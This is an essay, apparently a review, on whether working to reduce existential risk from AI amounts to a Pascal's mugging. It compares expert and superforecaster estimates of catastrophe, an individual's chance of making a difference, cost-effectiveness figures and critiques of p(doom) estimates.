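The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly higher than the worried group's estimate. Much of the disagreement was about speed. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years through extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery.

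Events since then give some reason to revise the low estimates upwards. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Underestimating how fast AI improves doesn't show that someone is wrong about whether it will kill people. But the superforecasters of 2022 linked the two, and the experts of 2026 judged catastrophe by 2050 five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress.

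One participant in discussions on the Effective Altruism Forum gives a still lower estimate, guessing that the chance of human extinction from any cause over the next ten years is about one in ten million. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which suggests a one in 100,000 chance of extinction in any decade. Humans live all over the globe and are much harder to wipe out than most mammals, so the participant divides that figure by a hundred. To revise the estimate by much, the participant would want to see something like an AI disaster that kills a million people within a year, or a quantitative model based on real data that gives a high risk.

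This is a serious argument about the dangers mammals have always faced, such as changes in climate and competition from other species, but it is weak evidence about a danger no mammal has faced before. Using it in 1945 to estimate the chance of a nuclear war would have been a mistake, because earlier mammals didn't have nuclear weapons. Even this estimate, one of the lowest anyone has argued for in detail, is a hundred billion times larger than one in 10¹⁸.

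### Why 1% is not Pascalian

The forum essay that puts the risk at perhaps 1% falls somewhere between these camps. Its author thinks most estimates from people in AI safety are too high, first because of who enters the field. People who conclude from the evidence that AI will soon kill everyone tend to get jobs trying to prevent it, while those who conclude that it will only automate software engineering do other work. Someone who says 50% can then feel moderate among colleagues who say 99%. The second reason is that AI has had its greatest success in software, the area its developers know best, and the author expects the physical world to be much harder.

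The author still won't put the chance of catastrophe much below 1%, mainly because the people building the technology say it might kill everyone. Engineers who work on electric aircraft or sodium-ion batteries would be baffled if asked whether their work might do the same. A 1% chance is also easy to picture, since about one person in a hundred has red hair. The author compares those who demand certainty before acting on AI with companies that used doubts about climate change and the ozone layer as a reason to keep polluting.

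The argument works against anyone who dismisses AI risk merely because a catastrophe is less likely than not. It doesn't show that 1% is the right estimate, and a developer's fear is evidence only to the extent that the developer has good reasons for it. But even if 1% is a thousand times too high, the risk would still be one in 100,000, comparable to the risk of an engine failure on a flight. The charge of Pascal's mugging depends on whether a reasonable sceptic could put the risk another ten or fifteen orders of magnitude lower.

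### What a Pascalian estimate would require

To get the baseline risk down to one in 10¹⁸, a sceptic could appeal to the four questions on which the two groups in the 2023 study disagreed: how long AI would take to far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These can be treated as four steps that must all go wrong by 2100, with each probability assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The calculation starts from the sceptics' own 90% chance of powerful AI by that date.

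If each of the four steps then has a one in five chance, the risk is 0.9 × (1/5)⁴, or 0.14%, close to the sceptics' estimate. If each has a one in ten chance, the risk falls to about one in 11,000. For the risk to be one in a million, each step must have a chance of about one in 31, and for it to be one in 10¹⁸, about one in 31,000. To hold that last estimate, a sceptic would have to be that confident about human society's response to an AI that was already trying and able to kill everyone, and just as confident about the other three steps.

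A sceptic could say that one of these steps is physically impossible. If the sceptic were certain of that, their estimate of the risk would be zero, but few people are entitled to such certainty. If there is some chance w that another view is correct, and on that view the probability of catastrophe is p, then the overall probability is at least w × p. Someone who is 99.9% sure that AI cannot cause an existential catastrophe, and who thinks that otherwise the sceptics in the 2023 study are about right, would put the risk at 0.001 × 0.0012, or slightly more than one in a million. To get to one in 10¹⁸, the same person would have to give those sceptics less than one chance in a quadrillion of being right.

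A critic could reply that a mugger could use this reasoning too, by asking what chance there is that he is telling the truth and multiplying from that figure. The calculation doesn't determine how much weight a view deserves. But the critic then has to explain why a group of experienced forecasters, chosen because they doubted that AI was dangerous, deserves no more weight than a stranger who claims to have magic powers.

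Historical comparisons don't easily yield Pascalian probabilities either. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, uses past cases that AI might resemble to estimate the chance that AI drives humanity extinct by 2070. The estimates range from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on how one interprets and combines the cases. Freitas-Groff concludes that AI risk "is not a case of Pascal's mugging" but that most of the comparisons don't support a probability of doom above 50%.

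Comparing AI with other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids, supernovae and biological weapons, gives the lowest estimates of the risk. One way of averaging the risks from these causes gives about one in 270,000 over fifty years. Comparing the arrival of AI with the arrival of humans gives the highest estimates, since as many as two-thirds of the large animals in some places died out when humans arrived. A sceptic can reasonably prefer the first comparison, but its estimate is still far higher than the odds in a Pascal's mugging.

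Past inventions show why the numbers stop falling. People have feared many inventions and none has caused human extinction, which is reassuring, but there haven't been that many of them. Freitas-Groff uses a standard formula for estimating an unknown rate from a short record. After n threatening inventions with no extinction, the estimated chance that the next one causes it is

**0.5 / (n + 1)**

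With 49 harmless inventions, the estimate is 1%. It would take about half a million harmless inventions to lower the estimate to one in a million, and 500 quadrillion to lower it to one in 10¹⁸. Freitas-Groff admits that the formula depends heavily on its starting assumption. A sceptic may choose a lower one, but their confidence then comes from that assumption and not from the record of harmless inventions.

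Doubts about when advanced AI will arrive are not a much stronger reason to think catastrophe unlikely. *The basic argument for AI safety*, another forum post, claims that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A commenter objects that the prior chance for any given decade is far below 1% and that there is little or no evidence that superintelligence is coming soon. Todd's review of recent forecasts makes the claim about evidence hard to maintain. If the prior is that low, catastrophe in the next few years is less likely, but someone who expects superintelligence in 2150 still has to estimate how likely catastrophe would be then.

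### Declining to give a number

Some critics reject such estimates altogether. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim that has no data behind it. Even people who give such figures partly agree. Harford reports that Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand inside an AI laboratory for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. In that case, it would be a mistake to treat the figure as a measurement, like the failure rate of an aircraft engine.

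These critics have a good point about how people use the numbers. Whether such probabilities mean anything at all is a separate question about evidence. But declining to estimate a risk is different from estimating that it is tiny. A critic who calls the case for reducing AI risk Pascalian because catastrophe is too unlikely is claiming that the probability is minute. Someone who thinks that nobody can know the probability can't consistently claim that, though they needn't accept anyone's estimate of 10% either.

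Harford also questions what these estimates are for. Forecasts are usually tested by setting a deadline and checking whether they came true, which doesn't work well for human extinction because nobody would be left to check. He sees more promise in forecasting smaller disasters, because people can check those forecasts and may learn something from them about the larger ones. On one such question, the 2026 panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and its median superforecaster gave 70%.

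Harford also recalls a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never thought seriously about whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Even a perfect forecast would have been little use to them. Similarly, a government that learned that the risk from AI was exactly 3% still wouldn't know whether to worry more about engineered viruses or about losing control of the AI.

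## How likely one person or one programme is to make the difference

A government that knew the exact risk from AI would still have to estimate how much of it anyone could remove, because p(doom), however high, measures only the size of the risk.

### God's coin

Thornley makes this point with a story. God will flip a coin at the end of time. If it lands heads, everyone goes to heaven, and if it lands tails, everyone goes to hell. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads in return for a passer-by's wallet. The passer-by thinks there is one chance in "a bajillion" that the stranger is telling the truth. The stranger points out that the coin will settle the fate of ten bajillion people. When the passer-by objects that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, the stranger says it can't be one, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50%.

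The reply is no reason to hand over the wallet, because although the danger is real, paying the stranger almost certainly does nothing about it. The same would be true if the danger were an asteroid with an even chance of hitting the Earth. So Thornley judges whether something is a mugging by the chance of making the difference.

Thornley thinks AI safety is not a Pascal's mugging because the outcome is undecided and almost anyone could influence a president or the head of an AI company through a chain of about four steps. The second reason is weaker, because influence fades along the chain. If each step has a one-in-100 chance of changing the next person's mind, a four-step chain has a one-in-100-million chance of working. That is still small, though much higher than the probabilities in a Pascal's mugging.

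One commenter asked for Thornley's own estimate of the chance of making the difference, given how many other people are trying to affect the same outcome, and how high that chance must be to justify a whole career rather than a small precaution like wearing a seatbelt. The post gives no figure. Another commenter described a more direct route to influence than a chain of acquaintances, saying that American policymakers are fairly easy to meet and that those in both parties already distrust the big technology companies. This makes influence more plausible but doesn't establish how likely it is.

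Others doubted that anyone makes the mistake Thornley describes. One said that everyone they knew who disliked giving to AI safety already thought the chance of influencing the outcome was too low. Thornley replied that people ought to be discussing that chance. Another said that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually arguing about what society or the American government should do, and assume that a government could greatly reduce the risk. Thornley agreed that this is safe to assume about a government, but thought the same assumption about one person considering a career change was far too doubtful to leave unstated. Another commenter said that the work might also backfire.

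### The same effort in three sizes

The chance of making the difference depends greatly on who is acting. For example, if the baseline risk is 1% and a research programme would remove a thousandth of it, the programme's chance of making the difference is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. If 1,000 people contribute equally to the programme, each has a one-in-100-million chance. If a society instead removes half the risk through many programmes and laws, its chance is one in 200.

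| Who acts | Share of the 1% risk removed | Chance of making the difference |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | a millionth | 1 in 100 million |
| One programme with 1,000 workers | a thousandth | 1 in 100,000 |
| A whole society | half | 1 in 200 |

Raising the baseline risk can increase the figures in the table by at most a hundredfold. Even if catastrophe were certain without the programme, the worker's chance of averting it would be one in a million. The share of the risk that the programme removes, however, could be arbitrarily small. If it were a billionth instead of a thousandth, each worker would have only a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting even a certain catastrophe.

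Assuming that everyone contributes equally is a simplification. If a programme would fail if anyone left, each worker's decision to stay preserves its whole one-in-100,000 chance of making the difference, whereas the last person to join an overstaffed programme may add nothing. An equal share of the chance is a reasonable guess for someone who doesn't know which kind of programme they are joining.

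A person's work can also be divided into hours, just as a careless pedestrian's habit can be divided into single crossings. A 40-year career contains about 80,000 working hours, so an average hour of the worker's time has a one-in-8-trillion chance of averting the catastrophe.

### When small shares add up

In 2013 Yudkowsky replied to the charge by starting from the effort as a whole. He had just written that he rejected ever multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts when it came to existential risk, and that anyone who plans a life around a one-in-10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certainly doomed in practice. A reader asked whether that ruled out giving $100 to MIRI, since such a small gift could raise its chance of success only very slightly.

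Yudkowsky answered that his rule applied to large projects, not to each dollar spent on them. When a large project either succeeds or fails, each added dollar changes the probability of success only slightly, and he saw nothing Pascalian in that. In his view, the reasoning would be Pascalian only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and someone used the size of the payoff to stop people asking whether a different effort would be better. He added that donors still need to compare these small changes in probability when deciding which of two projects to fund.

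Air safety is a good example of this reply. The forum essay *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* compares AI risk with engine failure and notes that a single precaution averts very few crashes. A pilot who skips a briefing will probably land safely, and may do so even if an engine fails. Yet few people think that pilots who prepare for every flight have fallen for a Pascal's mugging.

A commenter on Thornley's post turned the same idea into an argument by imagining that the passer-by can take a huge number of separate actions. Each requires a tiny sacrifice and has a tiny effect on the coin, but together they greatly improve everyone's prospects. Someone who rejects each action because its own effect is tiny will reject all of them, and so give up a near-certain gain that was well worth the total sacrifice. The commenter admitted that a society's decision to assign more people to AI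 safety differs somewhat from one person's decision to join, but argued that 10,000 people who all care about the outcome would still want all of them to join.

This argument works only if the actions' effects add up, which depends on why each action has a small chance of making the difference. Suppose the programme in the example removes a thousandth of the risk through steady improvements, such as tests that catch a few more dangerous systems. A hundred such programmes might remove about a tenth of the risk. But suppose instead the programme relies on a single theory of how to control AI, which has one chance in 1,000 of being right and would remove all the risk if it were. A hundred programmes based on that theory would still have only one chance in 1,000 between them.

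The stranger in the original story is an extreme case of the second kind. Either he can control the coin or he can't, and if he can't, giving him a million wallets would achieve no more than giving him one. An AI safety worker's chance of making the difference is usually small for both reasons, since nobody knows whether the field can succeed and each person does only a little of its work. Yudkowsky's reply addresses only the division of the work, so it doesn't help if the field itself has almost no chance.

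Critics later used this condition against Yudkowsky, after he had become very pessimistic about solving the problem in time. One wrote that people had been right to dismiss the comparison with Pascal's mugging when they were discussing the chance of catastrophe, but that the comparison was entirely appropriate if the chance of averting catastrophe was as small as Yudkowsky now seemed to think. The same critic offered to withdraw the objection if the chance of success was above 1%. Extreme pessimism can therefore strengthen the charge, because a person who is nearly certain of doom may also have to accept a very small chance of making the difference.

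People can also make almost any chance of success look tiny by listing everything that has to go right and leaving out the alternatives. Yudkowsky's example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who told his colleagues Leo Szilard and Isidor Rabi that a nuclear chain reaction was a "remote possibility", by which he meant 10%. Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if it means that we may die of it. Yudkowsky suspects that Fermi could have reached a far lower estimate of his chance of affecting events by adding steps, such as getting the military to pay attention. The physicists did get its attention, and if two or three attempts had failed, they could have tried again.

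### Votes and cures

A vote has a small chance of mattering for the same reason that one worker's contribution to a large project does. Suppose a voter has a one-in-100-million chance of deciding a national election, the same as the worker in the example, and the better government would be worth $1,000 to each of 300 million people. The vote is then worth $3,000 to the country in expectation. That is a good return on an hour spent voting, and few people would call voting for that reason a Pascal's mugging.

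Some commenters on Thornley's post thought the comparison was misleading. One argued that democracy works only if most people vote, so each vote helps to maintain it even when it doesn't change the result. Another noted that the size of a majority affects the policies parties choose. These benefits are reasons to vote even without deciding the election, and a failed attempt to prevent a catastrophe may have no similar benefit. But the $3,000 in the calculation doesn't include these benefits, so they can't explain why a one-in-100-million chance seemed worth taking.

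A more important difference is that voters together are certain to decide the election, while AI safety workers have no guarantee that their combined efforts will decide anything. Each vote has a small chance of mattering only because there are so many others. The voting example therefore shows that a tiny individual chance need not be Pascalian, but not that the AI safety field as a whole has a good chance of making a difference. A worker also gives up much more than the hour a voter spends, so a one-in-100-million chance is harder to justify, whether or not acting on it counts as a Pascal's mugging.

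Medical research is closer to AI safety than voting is, because the whole effort can fail. Most cancer researchers will never find a major treatment, yet nobody thinks they have been tricked into their careers. The commenter who rejected the voting comparison also rejected this one, arguing that a researcher at a leading institution has a decent chance of a breakthrough. Cancer research produces several useful advances a year, whereas in AI safety it is harder to make a difference and to know whether one has.

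The commenter is right that cancer researchers get clearer feedback than AI safety researchers. A new cancer drug can help some patients without curing the rest, and doctors can count the patients it helps. AI safety researchers can count the dangerous behaviours they find and correct, but they can't observe whether this prevented an extinction. Their chance of success is therefore much harder to estimate than a cancer researcher's, but that doesn't make it smaller. Early cancer researchers had no record of successes to point to either.

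### What a career buys

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, measures careers in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. Its three simple models all assume that AI poses a risk above 20% and that about 350 people were working to reduce it.

- If expanding the field from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by ten percentage points, with each recruit contributing equally, one extra career averts 10 microdooms, or has a one-in-100,000 chance of making the difference.
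- If a field of 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 points, but each recruit adds less than the one before, the next career averts 49.
- If the existing 350 people are already cutting the risk by ten points, and a tenth of them do 90% of the good, the typical worker averts 31 and the average worker 286.

The last model measures what existing workers achieve, which may be much more than a new recruit would add. One reason, according to a commenter on the post, is that other people might have done the same research a little later.

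All three models assume that the field can remove at least ten percentage points of risk, so anyone who doubts that has no reason to accept their results. A sceptic can, however, put in other numbers. If the risk is 0.12%, as the sceptics in the 2023 study estimated, and 10,000 people could remove half of it, the first model gives each recruit about a one in 16 million chance of making the difference. The answers also go out of date. In the second model, a field ten times larger would cut the value of the next career to about a tenth, or five microdooms. A commenter on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* said that few people produce such estimates for AI partly because the field changes so fast that each one soon becomes less useful.

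*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026) estimates how much good one more researcher at the start of a career would do, using assumptions about the risk, how far research can reduce it, who would otherwise have taken the job and how many people are at stake. With inputs that the author considers very conservative, a year of the researcher's work does as much good as giving a few million dollars to GiveWell's recommended charities. If $5,000 saves a life and eight billion lives are at stake, a year of work worth $3 million in donations corresponds to a one-in-13-million chance of averting the catastrophe. The author warns that the result is very sensitive to inputs that nobody knows.

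### What a million dollars buys

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Tarsney estimates how much $1 million could increase humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years. He wanted an estimate low enough that no one could accuse longtermists of choosing it to suit themselves. His example is pandemic research, but the method would work for any existential risk.

Tarsney first asks how much humanity could improve its chance of survival if it devoted all its labour to that goal for the whole thousand years. He considers one percentage point a very safe minimum. Five billion people working 2,000 hours a year would supply 10¹⁶ hours over that time. A million dollars pays ten people for a year, or 20,000 hours, which is two trillionths of the total. If every hour counts equally, the million dollars buys

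**(20,000 / 10¹⁶) × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴**

or one chance in 50 trillion. That is only 200 times better than the odds Pascal gave Bostrom's mugger.

Tarsney thinks the figure is almost certainly far too pessimistic, because the first efforts to reduce a risk usually achieve more than later ones, and work done 500 years from now can't prevent a catastrophe that happens before then. He thinks it would be reasonable to raise the figure by several orders of magnitude. For AI, shortening the thousand-year period would by itself raise it a lot. If the danger will be settled within 20 years, and all human labour during those years could reduce it by one percentage point, $1 million buys one chance in a trillion of preventing the catastrophe.

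Tarsney converts two earlier estimates into the same unit for comparison. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that spending $250 billion on protection against biological threats would remove at least 1% of the extinction risk from biotechnology, a risk they thought could be anywhere from about one in 600,000 to one in 50. The same year, Benjamin Todd estimated that $100 billion could reduce the total risk of extinction by one percentage point. More recently, a participant in a forum discussion quoted AI safety figures of $1.2 million and $2.5 million for each one-in-a-million reduction in the risk.

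The economist Jones considers spending by a whole country. In his main scenario, the baseline risk is 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, would achieve half of that maximum reduction, lowering the risk by a quarter of a percentage point.

| Estimate | Chance of making the difference per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Tarsney's deliberately low figure | 1 in 50 trillion |
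| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, biological risks | 1 in 16 trillion to 1 in 1.25 billion |
| Jones's main scenario, averaged over a year's GDP | 1 in 12 billion |
| Todd, all extinction risks | 1 in 10 million |
| Figures for AI safety from the forum discussion | 1 in 2.5 million to 1 in 1.2 million |

The highest figure is about 40 million times the lowest. Some of this gap reflects real differences, because the first million dollars spent on a neglected problem should achieve more than the average million in a $29 trillion programme. But most of the inputs are judgements, and Tarsney says nobody should take the figures he compares too seriously. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review of possible methods, calls randomised trials impossible in this field and rates direct estimates of risk reduction only a "maybe". It favours estimating intermediate results and checking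 whether the totals are plausible.

### What a society can do

The estimated probabilities are much larger for whole societies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the full report of the MIT survey of 272 experts. On average, the experts thought that pragmatic, cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations to reduce the risks would lower the five-year probability of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals people didn't intend) from about 17% to 9%. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as weapons design, they thought the probability would fall from 21.5% to about 12%.

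If the same proportion held for existential catastrophe, society could remove almost half the risk, as in the example. But the survey's threshold for a catastrophe was low, and preventing extinction might be much harder. The survey also described the efforts so briefly that the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

A one-in-200 chance of making the difference is not Pascalian by any ordinary standard, but it can still be too expensive to buy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the risk, even on estimates as low as those of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic. That calculation assumes the money removes the risk entirely. Jones allows for spending that is only partly effective, and the best level of spending in his model's main scenario is still 15.8% of GDP a year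 for ten years.

Jones's recommendation is hard to reconcile with his own inputs. Ten years of such spending would cost more than one and a half times annual GDP. It could remove at most half a percentage point of risk. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $50,000 per person, or about 60% of annual GDP per person. On these numbers, the programme would cost more than twice the most it could be worth to the people paying for it. The result could reverse if the baseline risk were higher, if the spending were more effective, or if the calculation included future generations, whom the main scenario leaves out.

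Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* argues that many cheaper measures pass the standard cost-benefit tests that governments already use, even if future generations count for nothing. It combines published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a risk of about 1.85% per decade of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. A commenter with experience of policy work noted that the paper's conservative estimate was $646 billion of benefits for $400 billion of spending, or about $1.60 for each dollar spent. The commenter doubted that this would persuade a government, because officials must also allow for overheads and for projects that go wrong.

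## What evidence stands behind the probabilities

Every estimate of what AI safety work achieves starts from a judgement about how likely a catastrophe is. Two people can give an event the same one-in-a-million probability, one because they have counted similar cases and the other only because they can't find a reason why it couldn't happen.

### Counting and guessing

A lottery ticket may have one chance in 100 million of winning. That probability is reliable because anyone can calculate it from the rules, and another year of draws would hardly change it. The chance of casting the decisive vote in an election is less certain but still comes from a model. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* cites early work that put this chance at k/n, where n is the number of voters and k is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the election looks.

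An event nobody has witnessed can still have a well-founded probability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the example of asteroids in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can estimate how often much larger ones happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The method works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event.

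AI has no similar record of small catastrophes. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers counting the deaths AI has already caused and finds too few to show a trend. Any trend would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but only from today's AI, and people are worried about later systems. So the count doesn't justify alarm or much reassurance.

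Without data, people sometimes argue that a catastrophe deserves a probability of at least 1% because nothing rules it out. In his blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit". Someone assigns a modest probability to a surprising claim without offering much new evidence for it, then relies on the enormous stakes to make the claim important. He objects that people can almost always name more claims of the same kind. If someone listed 200 independent ways for humanity to die out this century and gave each a 1% chance, humanity would have only a 13% chance of surviving all of them. Most of those figures would have to be far too high, and we would need evidence to tell which ones.

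### Pascal's scams

Nick Szabo made this complaint about evidence in 2012. A Pascal's scam, in the text that *Probability* (2013) reprints, is a movement or belief system that asks people to hope for or worry about something very improbable with very large consequences. Szabo starts with a bet. If someone has one chance in 1,000 of winning $1 billion, and doesn't mind risk or delay, expected value reasoning tells them to spend up to nearly $1 million worth of effort on it. That may be fine in a lottery with known odds. But in real life, Szabo argues, a low estimate almost always reflects poor evidence, which causes at least three problems:

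- Nobody can tell a very improbable event from an extremely improbable one, such as one in 1,000 from one in a billion.
- Nobody can say with much confidence what a proposed remedy would do, because there is no good way to simulate or test it.
- Advocates usually can't propose an experiment or observation that would show how likely the danger is.

Szabo takes the idea behind the first problem from the philosopher James Franklin, who uses the term "low-weight probabilities" for estimates that a little more evidence would change substantially. Szabo says that new evidence is as likely to divide such an estimate by some factor as to multiply it by the same factor, and that the poorer the existing evidence, the larger the factor.

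That can't be quite right if the original estimate was fair. Suppose it was one in 1,000, and new evidence is equally likely to change it to one in 100 or one in 10,000. The average of those two is about one in 200, which should have been the original estimate. For one in 1,000 to be fair, a tenfold fall must be ten times as likely as a tenfold rise. Poor evidence therefore doesn't by itself reduce the expected value of acting. A critic also has to show that estimates based on poor evidence tend to start too high. Szabo thinks they do, because of human imagination and bias.

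In the LessWrong discussion *[LINK] Nick Szabo* (2012), Szabo applied his three tests to asteroid risk and found that it passed. Astronomers can compute the odds from data, engineers can simulate ways to deflect an asteroid, and more observation improves the estimate. Szabo approved of spending most of the money on observation before anyone had settled on a solution. He thought AI risk failed the tests because people could imagine a robot apocalypse in almost endless ways, and nobody had proposed observations that would separate the likely ones from the rest.

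Szabo also predicted that specialised programs would keep beating general ones at any particular task, so that automation would arrive one algorithm at a time and people could deal with each danger as it appeared. That now looks wrong, since the leading AI systems of 2026 are general-purpose models. His error doesn't make the estimates he was criticising more reliable, but it shows that confident scepticism about AI could also rest on weak evidence.

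Another participant in the discussion compared AI research with asteroid defence. A search that took roughly $100 million to launch found more than 90% of the asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. The participant argued that preventing extinction is worth the same whatever the cause, so to take priority, AI research needs a better chance of success per dollar than asteroid defence, not just "some nonzero chance". On this argument, vast stakes alone can't settle which risk should take priority, but the missing probability still has to come from elsewhere.

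According to a further comment, the two sides can talk past each other because an advocate may sincerely believe that the danger is probable, while a listener who finds the argument weak may think its probability is tiny. The listener then faces a Pascalian choice even though the advocate doesn't.

### Whether governments should use the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar criticism to public policy. They describe three ways a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic: by generalising from similar past events, by deducing it from a reliable theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. They think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

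Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Their estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data they choose, which is accurate enough for selling insurance. People have tried to estimate AI risk in the same way, using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory doesn't help much either. Some researchers estimate how much computing power advanced AI will need by comparing it with the human brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control the AI.

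The probabilities therefore rest on judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call them "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, high estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the low estimates from superforecasters. The participants' explanations were mostly speculation of the kind anyone might offer.

Some argue that a good record on other questions can't settle who is right about AI risk, because the usual scoring methods barely penalize forecasters for exaggerating rare risks. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who makes the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

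Those numbers are so large partly because only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1%, and the rival's error on those is usually small. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. If a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that really had a one-in-a-million chance, the forecaster should expect about three to happen, with only a 5% chance that none would. But that would test the forecaster on ordinary rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor say that an excellent record of forecasting elections isn't a reason to trust someone's forecast of whether aliens will land next year.

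Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development on the basis of such figures, because a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. Banning companies from releasing AI models openly would be one such limit. They mention Pascal's wager when they discuss people who treat extinction as an almost unlimited loss, but their main objection would also apply to someone who counted only people alive today. A 1% risk to billions of people could justify drastic measures, so they want to know where the 1% came from. They don't claim that the true risk is Pascalian.

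One reader replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and that is also a judgement about an unprecedented event. Another reader pointed out that the baseline risk is hard to define. People can estimate the danger an asteroid would pose if nobody tried to deflect it. But companies make their AI systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, so it is unclear what "no effort" would mean. That makes it harder to say how much of the risk a particular safety programme removes.

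Harford doubts that the "ritual exchange of P(doom) estimates" is a good way to start serious conversations about regulation. He notes that people often make predictions as small talk, or to get attention or build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, had little success with his methods but did well by advertising the forecasts that came true. This is a reason to discount a dramatic number from someone who gains by announcing it, though the number could still be right.

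In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available. But he argues that policymakers needn't ask experts for probabilities, and recommends other ways to describe uncertainty. Even so, a government choosing between a cheap precaution and an expensive one has to judge, at least roughly, whether the danger is large enough to justify the extra cost.

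### The Challenger engineers

The philosopher Huw Price thinks that people who dismiss the danger have more to prove than people who warn of it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Cold weather had affected the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had warned their managers about the seals six months earlier, and on the day before the launch they argued for hours that it should be postponed. NASA officials objected angrily, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

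NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure on a shuttle flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. If the managers' figure were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one. Two of the 135 shuttle missions ended in the loss of the shuttle and its crew, which roughly matches the engineers' estimate.

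Price uses the example to answer the complaint that estimates of AI risk lack objective evidence. The shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials either. They combined what data they had with expert judgement, as people often must when they can't put off a decision. But Price accepts that the engineers' expertise was exceptionally clear. They had designed the parts they were worried about, whereas AI researchers are forecasting the behaviour of systems that nobody has built yet. The comparison is a good reason to take the researchers' warnings seriously, but a weaker reason to trust any particular percentage.

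Price also discusses Pascal's mugging, and grants that his principle might seem to forbid almost anything if someone claims that a big enough disaster could follow. He says that any practical answer must rely on the expertise of those giving the warning. He thinks the objection isn't relevant to AI because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". That answers critics who mistakenly believe the claimed probabilities are tiny, but not Narayanan and Kapoor, who know they are larger and think they have no basis.

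Price points to the harm of ignoring a real danger, while Narayanan and Kapoor point to the harm of restricting people because of an imaginary one. Different policies should require different amounts of evidence. Testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour takes few resources and would be useful even if the risk of extinction were negligible, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. A long ban on AI development would require much larger sacrifices and so needs much better evidence.

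### Fermi's 10%

Yudkowsky has suggested that a probability becomes Pascalian only when it approaches the limit of what people can meaningfully assert. Suppose humanity were sure of a wonderful future unless one particular person won the lottery. Yudkowsky wouldn't call it Pascalian to worry about that person winning, because the chance would be known, even though it was tiny.

Under this definition, the quality of the evidence matters as well as the size of the probability. A known chance of one in 100 million can be less Pascalian than an invented chance of one in a million. The dispute about AI then becomes a dispute about whether anyone can meaningfully say "10%", and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can. Yudkowsky doesn't always act on probabilities above his limit. He says he is usually happy to drop a one-off chance of 0.1% from his calculations, and would be uncomfortable building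 his life around even a 10% chance.

The 10% probability Fermi gave to a nuclear chain reaction, before anyone had produced one, is a historical test of such a judgement. Yudkowsky thinks Fermi should have gone higher. He argues that the least stable elements had decayed over billions of years, and that some of those that remained were probably close to sustaining a reaction. People could then make them sustain one by purifying and concentrating them. The fact that ordinary rocks don't explode was therefore little reason for doubt.

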